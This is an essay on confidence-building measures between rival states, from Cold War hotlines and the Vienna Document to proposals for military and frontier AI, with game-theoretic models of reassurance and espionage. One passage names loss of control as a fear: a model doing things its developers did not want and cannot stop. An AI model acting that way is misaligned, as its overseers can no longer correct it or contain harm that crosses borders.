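# Confidence-building measures between states on military and frontier AI

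## What confidence-building measures are and where they came from

Confidence-building measures are steps that rival governments take to tell each other what they are doing, so that neither goes to war over a misunderstanding. A government might announce a military exercise six weeks ahead, let foreign officers watch it, or maintain a hotline to an opponent's capital. The practice took its modern form in Europe during the Cold War. Researchers, companies and some governments have recently tried to develop similar measures for artificial intelligence.

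### A research rocket and the security dilemma

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage research rocket, a Black Brant XII, from an island off northern Norway to study the northern lights. Officers at a radar station in northwestern Russia detected what looked like a missile. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022), the rocket's altitude and range closely matched those of the Trident II, a missile carried by American submarines, and Russia put its strategic forces on high alert. President Boris Yeltsin, his defence minister and the chief of the general staff each received a briefcase for ordering a nuclear strike. One commander reportedly mistook the rocket's separating stages for extra warheads. The officers could see that it was not an attack once the last stage fell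 into the ocean.

On 21 December 1994, Norway's foreign ministry had sent the embassies in Oslo a note giving the type of rocket, a launch window from 15 January to 10 February, and the areas where each stage would probably come down. Smithsonian Magazine reports that dozens of countries, including Russia, received the notice, but that it never reached the radar technicians. Nobody has fully explained why. The Nuclear Museum suspects a bureaucratic error that kept the message from Russian officials altogether. Someone in Moscow may instead have filed the note because it seemed routine, since the range had already launched hundreds of smaller rockets. In either case, any scheme of advance notice depends on the information reaching the people who watch the radar.

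The launch had no military purpose. It alarmed the Russians because American submarines could strike their country at short notice, and because Russia still had Cold War procedures for firing its missiles on warning of an attack. Each side had taken these precautions for its own safety, but they made the other side more nervous.

Political scientists call this the security dilemma, which John Herz set out in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Where groups live side by side with no authority above them, each has to fear attack, so each gathers power. The others then feel less safe and prepare for the worst, and no group feels safe enough to stop. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives a naval example. Britain needed a large fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same fleet could raid any coast and cut off any colony, as Germans before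 1914 knew.

Good intentions do not guarantee cooperation, as Jervis showed with a story of Rousseau's. Several hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but anyone who leaves to chase a rabbit gets a small meal and spoils the hunt for the rest. Every hunter likes the stag best, but one who doubts that the others will stay will chase the rabbit. Suppose a hunter values a share of the stag at 4, a rabbit caught while the others wait at 3, a rabbit when everyone chases rabbits at 2, and waiting alone at 1. (Jervis gives only the order; the scores are illustrative.) If a hunter thinks the others will stay with probability *p*, staying is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) and leaving is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so staying is better only when *p* is above one half. Raising the value of waiting alone from 1 to 1.5 lowers that threshold to one third.

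Confidence-building measures can raise *p* by giving a state information about its rival's plans, and they reduce the harm from betrayal by giving early warning. They do little to stop a government that wants a war. *Confidence-Building Measures in the 1980s* (Dewitt, Huldt and colleagues, 1984), a set of conference papers, gives the example of President Sadat of Egypt, who chose to fight a limited war in 1973 to achieve political goals. It concludes that such measures are unlikely to prevent wars of that kind.

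Scholars still disagree about how severe the security dilemma is. Jervis thought it eased when states were hard to conquer or when defence was easier than attack. In *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, Rosato (2026) argues that great powers are always caught in it and that it almost invariably makes them compete. If Rosato is right, openness will not end competition between great powers, though it could keep a false alarm from turning into a war.

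### What counts as a confidence-building measure

In the early 1980s, the Norwegian scholar Johan Jørgen Holst defined confidence-building measures by their psychological effect. In the version of his definition that Dewitt and colleagues reprint, the measures give a government "assurance of mind" and lead it to believe that other states mean what they announce about their security policies. Holst also wanted the measures to help states notice possible threats, because a state that knows the normal pattern of another's military activity can more easily spot a departure from it.

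*AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, puts more weight on the means. It defines confidence-building measures as actions that states take, alone or together, to build trust and prevent unintended wars, generally through transparency, notification and monitoring. Taken together, the two definitions roughly describe a measure that gives a rival information or contact to lower the risk of war by mistake, without limiting weapons. If it works, it produces reassurance, meaning that the rival thinks an attack or a deception is less likely than before.

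In arms control, as Horowitz and Scharre use the term, states agree to forgo certain weapons or certain uses of them. Confidence-building measures set no such limits. A government that announces a military exercise, for example, gives up some secrecy but no weapons. These measures also differ from verification, which means checking whether a state keeps a binding promise. They may include checks but do not depend on them. Allies promise to help each other against a third party, whereas confidence-building measures are for governments that might end up fighting each other.

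In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, Puscas (2022) writes that the measures are voluntary and cannot replace treaties. Being voluntary makes them harder to enforce, but it has also at times encouraged states to take part.

The distinction between confidence-building measures and arms control is not always clear. In the 1984 papers, James Macintosh classed the measures as a variety of arms control and included restrictions on where and how armies may operate. Some European agreements contained such restrictions, which limited what an army could do at short notice but not how many weapons it could have.

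### From the hotline to Open Skies

European armies were inviting foreign officers to watch their exercises before the First World War, and Darilek (1998), in *East–West Confidence-Building*, thinks modern confidence-building measures probably began with this practice. He also describes the military liaison missions that the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France set up in occupied Germany after 1945. The missions were ostensibly meant to improve relations among the victors, but all four countries soon used them to gather intelligence. The question of when a rival will see openness as reassurance and when as spying is therefore older than the formal agreements, which began after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 brought the two superpowers close to nuclear war.

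- 1963: The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline, a direct link between their leaders.
- 1971: They promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained nuclear detonation.
- 1972: They signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, with rules against dangerous manoeuvres and simulated attacks between warships.
- 1975: In the Helsinki Final Act, 35 states from both blocs and neutral Europe undertook to give 21 days' notice of manoeuvres by more than 25,000 troops.
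- 1986: With the Stockholm Document they made notice compulsory, doubled it to 42 days and allowed inspections that the host could not refuse.
- 1990: With the Vienna Document they added a yearly exchange of information about their armed forces.
- 1992: Members of both former blocs signed the Open Skies Treaty, which allows observation flights over one another's territory.

The superpowers had little interest in the 1975 measures. According to Darilek, neutral and nonaligned states pressed for them because they resented being excluded from the two alliances' talks on troop reductions. The measures were meant to reduce secrecy, and with it suspicion and the risk of war by miscalculation. They did not stop the Soviet Union from staging large exercises near Poland's borders in 1981 to intimidate reformers there, and the stricter Stockholm terms were partly a response.

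Confidence-building measures have a mixed record outside Europe. India and China signed agreements on conduct along their disputed border in 1996 and 2005, but their soldiers fought there in 2020. The soldiers mostly refrained from using firearms, and Horowitz and Scharre think the agreed norms probably reduced the number of deaths. When the underlying dispute remains, such measures may limit fighting without preventing it.

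### Why AI is a harder object

Tank divisions suited confidence-building measures because governments owned them, visiting officers could see them, and anyone could count them. The Stockholm rules could therefore require notice of military activities involving at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. Every form of AI lacks at least one of these three properties, and military AI and frontier AI lack different ones.

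Military AI is AI used in weapons, targeting, command, intelligence or other military work. Governments control it, even when they buy it from contractors. Counting drones doesn't show how they will behave, because two identical aircraft may run very different software. Horowitz and Scharre expect governments to find it harder to judge each other's strength as more of that strength depends on software. Military AI also has no natural unit to count, since militaries use the same methods to screen recruits and to pick targets. Rivals can still observe conduct, such as whether an uncrewed ship keeps its distance or fires only after someone fires at it.

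Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and private companies build most of them. A defence ministry can announce its own exercises, but it needs a company's cooperation to describe what that company has trained. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, warn that officials may struggle to give other states assurances about abilities they do not know exist in their own country.

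Inspecting a model would not help much, because it is a file of numbers, called model weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Developers often learn what a model can do only by testing it after training, so even its owner has no complete list of its capabilities. Outsiders can count some of the chips and data centres, but better algorithms and freely available models make the amount of hardware a less reliable guide to what someone can do with it.

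Military and frontier AI overlap. By 2023 companies were offering defence customers products built on general models, such as Donovan, which Scale AI marketed for military decision-making. A government that wants to reassure a rival about its armed forces may therefore have to say something about a commercial product.

### What governments are afraid of

Accidents between autonomous systems are the most familiar worry. A human patrol commander can follow an order to defend a border claim without starting a war. Horowitz and Scharre wrote in 2021 that no AI could act on guidance that broad, which is less true now that models follow loose instructions fairly well. The rest of their argument still holds. If a drone crosses a border or opens fire, the other government has to guess whether anyone meant it to, and if the drone has lost its radio link, its owner cannot call it back.

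The second fear is that fighting in a crisis will move faster than people can follow. American writers have called this "hyperwar", and Chinese writers have called it a battlefield "singularity". It could happen even if no government wants it, as long as each side expects the other to hand decisions to machines first. That expectation also tempts both sides to cut testing short.

Time pressure also makes people rely on automated systems. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 civilians. According to Shoker and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system first identified the airliner as a military aircraft, and the crew continued to believe this after the system had corrected itself. The commander of another American ship nearby had correctly judged that the plane was civilian, but he trusted Aegis over his own judgment and did not speak up.

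AI in nuclear command raises the same problem with far higher stakes. Machine learning usually needs many examples, and nobody has a record of real nuclear attacks to train a warning system on. In 1995 the decision lay with a president who reportedly doubted that the attack was real. One strategic argument for automation is that a leader who is sure that retaliation will follow even if he dies has less reason to fire on an ambiguous warning. The Soviet Union reportedly built a partly automatic system for retaliation, called Perimeter. Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge this argument, which is one reason a state might refuse to rule such systems out.

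Concern that one side will take a sudden lead in frontier AI has a close precedent in the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Jervis recalls that some American advisers thought their country's margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates of a crash programme thought such a lead would almost certainly bring catastrophe. A government that thinks about frontier AI as the second group thought about the bomb will take a rival's silence as a sign that it is racing ahead, and may act before the rival gains a lead.

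Loss of control means that a model does things its developers did not want and cannot stop. Unlike the other fears, it is something no government would have chosen, and the damage could easily cross borders. A rival might also mistake the model's behaviour for a deliberate attack, as the radar officers did with the rocket.

### The first two lists of proposals

Later proposals often draw on two lists of measures, the first of which is in the 2021 CNAS paper by Horowitz and Scharre. The two men offered their ideas for discussion without endorsing any in particular. Scharre had earlier led the Pentagon working group that drafted the US policy on autonomous weapons.

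- For military AI in general, they suggested public principles of responsible use, meetings between academics that commit no government (diplomats call these Track II), talks between armed forces, and a code of conduct.
- Against accidents, they suggested public commitments to testing, openness about test procedures, common test standards and joint civilian research on safety. They also proposed an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems that would borrow from the naval one of 1972, markings to show how autonomous a machine is, and areas closed to autonomous systems.
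- For nuclear weapons, they suggested a commitment to human control over every launch decision, and a ban on arming uncrewed submarines, bombers or fighters with nuclear weapons.

The last item is a limit on weapons, so by the paper's definition it looks like arms control. Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge a drawback to the testing proposals, since a rival that learns to test properly will have better weapons as well as fewer accidents. They leave each government to decide whether to fear a rival's accidents or its better weapons more.

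The second list came from a workshop that OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, at the University of California, held for companies, officials, academics and civil society. Shoker and colleagues published the results in August 2023. The participants wanted crisis hotlines and a way to share reports of AI incidents. They wanted developers to mark AI-generated content so that others could trace it, and to publish system cards, which describe a model's intended uses, limits and test results. They also proposed sharing test data and holding joint exercises, including red teaming (deliberate attempts to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model).

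Most of this work fell to companies, some of which were already doing it. The workshop added the then-untested idea that the same practices might calm relations between states. Its participants acknowledged that they could not say which events should count as an incident. They also noted that outsiders cannot easily check a system card, that a government may have reasons to overstate or understate what its models can do, and that some image watermarks do not survive ordinary file compression.

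The United States and China took official steps of this kind in 2026. In September, the US government announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for the two governments to warn each other of AI incidents.

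## When information reassures a rival and when it helps a spy

Almost any fact a government shares about its forces to calm a rival could also help that rival act against it. A map of radar stations may show a neighbour that the country is preparing to defend itself, but it also shows the neighbour where to aim. Before releasing the map, the government should ask whether a state with hostile plans would be reluctant to release a similar one, and how much the map would help the neighbour compete with, target or copy the country. Collecting information for those purposes is intelligence gathering, even if the collector calls it something else.

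### What a hostile state would not do

A government that is planning an attack can promise peace as easily as one that isn't, so a sensible rival learns little from such promises. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), the American political scientist Andrew Kydd showed that trustworthy states can reassure each other by taking risks for the sake of cooperation, if they are more willing to take those risks than untrustworthy states are. He applied the idea to Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader. In 1988 Gorbachev announced, without asking for anything in return, that he would cut his armed forces by half a million men, whom a leader planning to invade Western Europe would have wanted to keep.

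An accepted offer reassures a rival less if a hostile state would also be likely to accept. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that a state is hostile. The rival proposes that they exchange visits to their test ranges, and expects that a peaceful state would accept 90% of the time. If a hostile state would accept with probability *h*, by Bayes' rule the rival should put the chance of hostility at *h* / (*h* + 0.9) once the state has accepted.

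| How often a hostile state would accept | Belief that the state is hostile, after it accepts | Belief that the state is hostile, after it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 40% | 80% |
| 20% | about 18% | about 89% |

At 90% both kinds of state behave alike, so the rival learns nothing from the answer. At 20% an acceptance is strong evidence of peaceful plans. A refusal is then strong evidence against them, so a proposal that could reassure the rival can also make a peaceful but reluctant government look hostile. The rival's starting belief matters too. If the rival began 80% sure that the state was hostile, even the acceptance in the bottom row would lower that only to about 47%.

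### How large the first step should be

Kydd also modelled how two wary states could build trust gradually. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, use a version in which both states choose whether to cooperate in each of two rounds. A peaceful state scores 2 if both cooperate and 1 if only the other does. A hostile state scores 1 if both cooperate and 2 if only the other does. Either kind scores 0 if neither cooperates and −1 if it alone cooperates. The first round is weighted by a factor α relative to the second, so a small α means a small opening step.

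Let *t* be the chance that the other state is peaceful. In the helpful outcome, peaceful states cooperate in the first round and hostile states don't, so everyone knows whom they face in the second. A hostile state will cheat in the first round only if that round matters enough, which with these scores means that α is at least 2*t*. Otherwise it will pretend to be peaceful and cheat later. When *t* is below one half, a peaceful state will risk cooperating in the first round only if α is no more than 2*t* / (1 − 2*t*). Both conditions hold for α between about 0.67 and 2 if *t* is one third, and between 0.2 and 0.25 if *t* is one tenth.

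Kydd concluded that a suitable opening step always exists, however deep the mistrust. The arithmetic supports his conclusion, but the range of suitable steps is narrow when trust is low, and governments do not know each other's scores precisely. Scholars who think great powers cannot escape the security dilemma, such as Rosato, say that in practice a step will be either too dangerous for a peaceful state to take or easy enough for a hostile one to fake.

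Yoder and Haynes tested the game on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, at Purdue University. They told each player to be "benign" or "hostile", paid players by their results, and varied the first-round stakes and the chance that a partner was benign. Fewer than 60% of cooperative signals came from benign players when the opening stakes were smallest, compared with nearly 85% when they were largest. Pairs of benign players cooperated most often in the second round when the opening stakes were in between, as Kydd had predicted.

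The students trusted each other much less than the theory predicted. When each partner had only a one-in-three chance of being benign, 60 to 80% of benign pairs ended in conflict even at moderate stakes. Students playing for a dollar are a poor proxy for generals, but it is hard to see why generals would trust each other more easily.

People also interpret the same signal differently. *The Price of Peace* (2020) reports survey experiments on Americans' views of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The people who changed their minds most were those who needed reassurance least, so a concession by Iran polarized opinion further. A government choosing what to reveal should therefore consider the most suspicious officials on the other side, who will probably be the ones studying the information.

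Conduct that is easy to fake may still reassure a rival if it lasts. Yoder and William Spaniel argue in *Costly Concealment* (2022) that a state can reassure others by keeping up a cooperative story in public, because a hostile state has the burden of hiding its real policy behind the same story. Their argument strengthens the case for routine exchanges. Ten years of consistent declarations about military AI are harder to fake than one declaration, because a dishonest government would have to keep many offices telling the same lie.

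### Why arms agreements are rare

A disclosure can convince a rival and still be a mistake, because the rival may use it against the state that disclosed it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main reason states seldom agree to limit weapons, even though an agreement would save both sides money they spend on an arms race. The usual explanation is fear of secret cheating, but they argue that a state can always dispel that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere. In their account, it refuses because inspectors who can see cheating can often see targets and weaknesses as well.

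In the model, one state might arm and another monitors it. Monitoring must reveal enough that the first state would not gain by arming secretly, but not so much that the second would do better to exploit what it learns than to keep the agreement. An agreement can work only if some level of monitoring meets both conditions.

The floor comes from a comparison of gains and losses. In each period, secret arming succeeds with probability λ. If it has not yet succeeded, the watcher detects it with probability τ. Let *G* be what the new weapons would win, *k* the cost of the programme, and *S* the largest reward that the watcher can offer for good behaviour. The arming state forfeits that reward if the watcher catches it or if the finished weapons come to light. Leaving aside a discount for the future, cheating does not pay when

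(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

With *S* = 10, *G* = 40 and *k* = 1 (again invented numbers), the watcher needs at least a 22% chance of detection in each period if λ is 0.1. If arming works twice as fast, with λ at 0.2, the watcher needs 62.5%. Suppose that any openness that gives more than a 40% chance of detection would also expose enough for a successful attack. An agreement is then possible for the slower weapon, with a detection chance between 22 and 40%, but not for the faster one, even though both states would be better off without the race. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that the main results hold when both sides can arm.

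A state can safely reveal less when other secrets sit beside the thing being inspected, and its rival needs to see more when the weapon is small, quick to make, or hard to tell from civilian goods. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing nuclear explosive material with a ban on making it into bombs. Production needs a few large plants that work slowly. Bomb-making could happen at any of many military bases, under cover of ordinary explosives testing, and inspectors would have to visit them all. An inspection also reveals less about a country with a free press and civilian factories than about a closed one, because outsiders already know more about it.

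### Iraq, battleships and one missile plant

In their most painful case, Iraq under Saddam Hussein had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors, mostly at presidential palaces and at the offices of the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam's life. The United States was meanwhile helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors would endanger the regime.

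Senior Americans took the obstruction as proof that Iraq had something to hide. As the belief-updating example shows, they wrongly assumed that a disarmed Iraq would nearly always accept full inspection. A refusal is weak evidence when honest governments also have good reason to refuse. If a disarmed Iraq would have accepted full inspection only 30% of the time and an armed one 20%, a refusal should have raised an even-handed observer's belief that Iraq was armed from 50% to about 53%, not 89%.

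Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections. Shipyards built these ships in the open over several years, and spies could count them. The same governments could not agree to limit aircraft or armies, which they could expand quickly from civilian factories and conscripts. Those limits would have required inspectors, whom Britain did not want. Its stocks of war material had run so low that its navy minister spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and the government feared that France would stop believing in its guarantee against Germany. Britain was hiding weakness, which outsiders could easily have mistaken for an aggressive plan.

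The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which abolished a class of American and Soviet land-based missiles, had the opposite outcome. The missiles moved on trucks, so satellites could not track them. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but American officials later decided they could not accept their own proposal because Soviet inspectors would have seen stealth technology and radar. The second round of talks succeeded with continuous inspection at a single production plant. A sensor there showed whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

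The Soviets also changed their minds because the political leadership came to suspect that the generals were using secrecy to cover waste and incompetence. Inspections would embarrass the army but hardly weaken it. Officials judge how dangerous a disclosure would be, and some have their own reasons to exaggerate the danger.

Confidence-building measures should be easier to agree on than the treaties in this model because they impose no limits. A rival can feel a little safer without catching every hidden weapon, so states can reveal less than a treaty would require. The most they can safely reveal stays the same, because a visitor who has come to build trust can find a target as well as an inspector can.

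### Other explanations

Some critics think espionage explains much less than this. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that America wants stability while its rivals want to overturn the existing order, and that these opposed aims make meaningful arms control impossible. If he is right, better-designed sensors would not help. The 1987 treaty is evidence against the strong form of his claim, although Gorbachev's aims had arguably changed by then. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, accepts that the espionage problem is real but thinks other questions come before it, starting with why adversaries negotiate at all.

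Domestic politics is another possible explanation. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an article on verifying limits on AI, points out that neither number came from a technical measurement. Each government was deciding how much doubt it could accept. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive inspection. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher, a historian of verification, who argued that politicians decide what counts as adequate verification. Coe and Vaynman counter that domestic opponents have influence only because the checks that would satisfy them are too dangerous to accept. Both explanations fit the 1963 negotiations fairly well.

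### What this means for AI

Daley applies the trade-off to an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any AI training run above a certain size. The data centres are easier to monitor because they are large and use a lot of power. But to check a declaration, a monitor might want to know how many chips a site has, how they connect, how busy they are and what they are working on. These facts would also show how fast the country could mobilise its computers, where the bottlenecks are, and which sites do secret work. Daley compares the problem with monitoring fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons in the same building.

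Better technology can make governments less willing to share information. Horowitz and Scharre suggested in 2021 that AI used for intelligence might make military power easier to see, and so make miscalculation less likely. Daley agrees that automated analysis could catch a forbidden training run, but the same analysis could extract secrets from harmless-looking data. A series of usage totals, combined with satellite pictures and hiring records, might reveal a laboratory's schedule. A government therefore has to consider what a rival will be able to infer from stored data in five years. It then shares less, so the rival becomes less sure and asks for more.

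The two questions have rather different answers when applied to five things a government might reveal about AI. The entries below are judgements, because nobody has measured these values.

| Disclosure | Value to a worried rival | Value to a competitor or attacker | Would a hostile state hesitate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test methods | Moderate: shows whether the other side takes accidents seriously | Low to moderate: helps others build reliable systems, and hints at faults the tests would miss | Hardly |
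| Test results | High: shows what a system can do and where it fails | High: a list of failures is a list of ways to attack | Yes, unless it can choose which results to show |
| Computing capacity | High: shows whether a sudden lead is possible | Moderate as a national total, high site by site | Yes, if it is planning a secret sprint |
| Model weights | High in principle, after long testing | Very high: the recipient has the model | Yes, and so would a peaceful state |
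| Planned military uses | High if true | Moderate: reveals doctrine and gaps in it | Not over a bare statement |

Model weights are the clearest case. A rival that held them could study the model for months and learn more than it would from any report. It could also copy the model, remove its safeguards and look for weaknesses. Peaceful and hostile governments would both almost always refuse to share weights, so the rival would learn almost nothing from a refusal. If 2% of peaceful states and 1% of hostile ones would agree, a refusal would raise the rival's estimate that the state is hostile from 50% to about 50.3%.

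Test methods are a good place to start because a government can publish them at little risk. But a hostile government can publish them too, so publication alone is not very convincing. It becomes more convincing when the government shows that its own forces follow the methods, for example by letting a rival see a programme that it delayed after a failed test. Horowitz and Scharre's worry that sharing test methods would give a rival better weapons still applies.

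It is harder to decide whether to share results and computing capacity, because the worried rival and the attacker want much the same facts. The answer depends mostly on the level of detail. A rival that fears an accident needs to know that a drone breaks off when it loses its radio link, but not which jamming frequency cuts the link. A rival that fears a sudden lead in frontier AI can learn a good deal from a country's total computing capacity, and a list of data centre addresses would add little except targets. A government that is behind and would rather not confirm it will be uncomfortable disclosing even the total.

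Of the information a government can share about military AI, its account of how it plans to use the technology comes closest to what a rival most wants to know, but is also the easiest to fake. The account is more credible if the rival can compare it with something visible, such as how uncrewed ships behave at sea; otherwise, the rival has only the government's word.

All of this assumes that both sides want to avoid surprises. A state that expected a lasting, decisive advantage from being first would reveal only what it could not hide, because, as Daley notes, it would have no reason to give warning of anything.

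### Intentions first or capabilities first

China and the United States have disagreed for decades about which kind of openness matters. According to *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019), a working paper from CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, China has historically put more value on declarations of intent, rules of behaviour and self-restraint. The United States has wanted numerical limits, detailed checks and openness about operations. In the paper's account, progress came when Chinese leaders believed that others were moving towards their ideas, but those hopes were repeatedly disappointed.

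China's case for secrecy is mostly about nuclear weapons. When it tested its first bomb in 1964, it promised never to use nuclear weapons first. The Belfer Center's *China's Nuclear Transparency Options* records that later Chinese papers connected that promise to a small force meant only for retaliation. A small force is safest when an enemy cannot be sure how many missiles it has or where they are. A country with thousands of warheads gives up much less by publishing a count.

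A Chinese delegate argued in May 2025 that a single reporting template for every nuclear power would "only reinforce the strategic advantages of some countries" and harm the security of others, according to remarks on the website of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. An American had just pointed out that the United States had disclosed its warhead numbers twice in four years, and the delegate replied that China did not have over 5,000 weapons to display.

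That November, China's State Council Information Office restated the position in *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025). The document says that transparency should be voluntary and suited to each country's conditions, that openness about "intentions and policies" has the most practical value, and that a promise of no first use is the most practical transparency measure. In April 2026, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said China was as open about nuclear matters as its national security allowed.

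The American answer is that outsiders cannot see a government's intentions, which can change quickly. Weapons take years to build, so counting them gives a warning that promises do not. China's nuclear build-up has intensified this complaint. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) reported that China's November white paper on arms control gave only a limited glimpse of the reasons for the build-up. An Australian commentary in The Strategist, *Want an explanation for China's nuclear build-up?*, complained that a proper explanation would have reassured the region. Rust (2025), writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, thought that detailed disclosure had never been likely.

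The Chinese position is weakest on intentions, because the critics in effect asked China for a fuller account of them, and this is the kind of openness it says it prefers. The historical record does support China's strongest point, the fear of exposing a smaller force. Britain made the same argument when its stocks were low, and American officials between the wars refused inspections partly because Japan would have learned too much about the defences of the Philippines. Coe and Vaynman found that the United States pressed for inspections during the Cold War partly because the Soviet Union could already learn so much from American newspapers. Governments tend to favour the kind of openness that does them the least harm.

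The argument has carried over into AI. Before President Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the American aim as "moving from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) compares the two governments' accounts of the visit. The Chinese account mentioned exchanging views, preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control, while the American account listed the new dialogue and incident channel and gave a date for the next session. China again prefers principles, although the two sides agreed on the channel.

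### One dialogue, two readings

The two leaders agreed on a new round of AI safety talks in Beijing in May 2026. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), a *South China Morning Post* report, covers an event in San Francisco that July where former American officials defended the talks. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said that talking was "how we get visibility into where China is going" with AI, including its successes and failures. If America shut itself out, she said, it would lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

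Chu gave a sensible answer to Americans who doubt that the talks are worth having, but a Chinese security official could read it as an admission of intelligence gathering. Every item she mentioned would also help to reassure a worried government, which can learn that a rival is not about to take a decisive lead by finding out how its AI projects are going and where they have failed. The same knowledge becomes intelligence when someone wants to use it against the side that supplied it, and the host of a meeting cannot tell whether its guests intend to do so.

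Chu was speaking as a former official, so her remarks do not prove that Washington treats the talks as a way to gather intelligence. But they do show a problem that careful design will not remove. Governments have to defend these measures at home, and the easiest way to win over hawks is to promise them useful secrets, but the rival's hawks can read about those promises too.

### What might make access acceptable

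The cases so far suggest five features that make a state more willing to let outsiders in. We can test these claims against the Open Skies flights, the visits between nuclear weapons laboratories and the other cases that follow.

- Equal terms. A state accepts intrusion more readily when it may intrude in the same way. The Chinese objection suggests a complication, since one rule can cost the weaker side more. If identical rules are what counts, weak states should sign up as willingly as strong ones.
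- A narrow question. Visitors come to settle one point agreed beforehand, such as whether a missile is of the banned type. If this matters, governments that refuse general access should agree to specific access at the same site, as both superpowers did in the 1980s.
- Limited instruments. The visitors' equipment can answer the agreed question and little else, and the host can examine it first. Daley wants something similar for AI, which he calls "filterability": the host should be able to check what a monitoring system collects, keeps and passes on. He regards it as unproven against a determined state.
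- The host present. Escorts can see where visitors go and whom they meet, which might have eased Saddam's fear of plotters among the inspectors. Escorts can also steer visitors away from anything awkward, so a rival may find a closely escorted visit less convincing.
- Results shared. Both sides receive the same data. The host then knows what the visitors learned, and neither side can easily invent a finding. If this matters, states should complain most about arrangements in which one party keeps the records to itself.

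## Declaring how AI systems are tested and what they are for

Writing is the easiest way for a government to reveal information it has decided is safe to share. Nobody has to travel or open a base to foreigners, and officials can check every line before they send it. But a rival learns little from policy papers that a government publishes only when the news is good. A declaration regime takes away most of the government's choice about when to publish.

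States in such a regime fill in a common form, so readers can compare countries with each other and track each country over time. They submit it by a fixed date, which makes a missing return easy to notice and stops governments from timing their disclosures to suit a dispute. Any recipient may ask questions about a return. Once a year the members meet to discuss the returns, the gaps in them and any changes the form needs. Regimes of this kind have covered conventional armies in Europe and biology laboratories around the world for more than thirty years.

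### The yearly exchange between European armies

The Vienna Document is a political commitment among the 57 members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which include the United States, Russia and the Central Asian republics. According to the OSCE's summary, members tell each other every year about their troops, major weapons, deployment plans and budgets. The main report is due by 15 December.

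*The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Nicolò Miotto of the OSCE's Conflict Prevention Centre, describes the Vienna Document's separate chapter on defence planning. Under it, governments explain how they expect the size, training and equipment of their forces to change, and which doctrines and budgets go with the changes. Where they have the figures, they also estimate research spending for the fourth and fifth years ahead. Any member can ask another to clarify its submission. Members discuss the submissions at a yearly assessment meeting, and senior officers, diplomats and academics discuss changes of doctrine at a separate seminar.

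The US Joint Chiefs of Staff (2006) described how three Pentagon offices shared the work that the forms require. One oversaw compliance, another wrote policy and handled the planning chapter, and a third made sure there were enough trained linguists.

Most members do send their data. Rosa Hernández (2023), in *Russia Refuses Annual Vienna Document Data Exchange*, reported that 50 of the 57 had sent theirs for 2023 by that February. Armenia, Mongolia, Poland and Ukraine were late, and Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan had sent nothing for years. Russia refused in a letter of 16 January 2023, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia refuses to disclose information about its armed forces to OSCE* (2023). The Russian delegate Konstantin Gavrilov, who wrote the letter, complained that the Czech Republic had stopped honouring its commitments towards Russia and that Ukraine was refusing to take part. He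 wrote that any Russian data would reach both countries anyway.

In August 2022 Russia's defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, said that without trust the checking of such data "actually becomes a source of intelligence information". In June 2025 a Russian delegate put it more bluntly in *Statement by Mr. Vladimir Kravchenko* (Kravchenko, 2025), saying that Russia's opponents had passed information about Russian sites to a "third party", evidently Ukraine, which used it for strikes. He was explaining why Russia had sent no data for 2024, although it had answered all three reminders that the forum's Estonian chair sent in May about three different exchanges.

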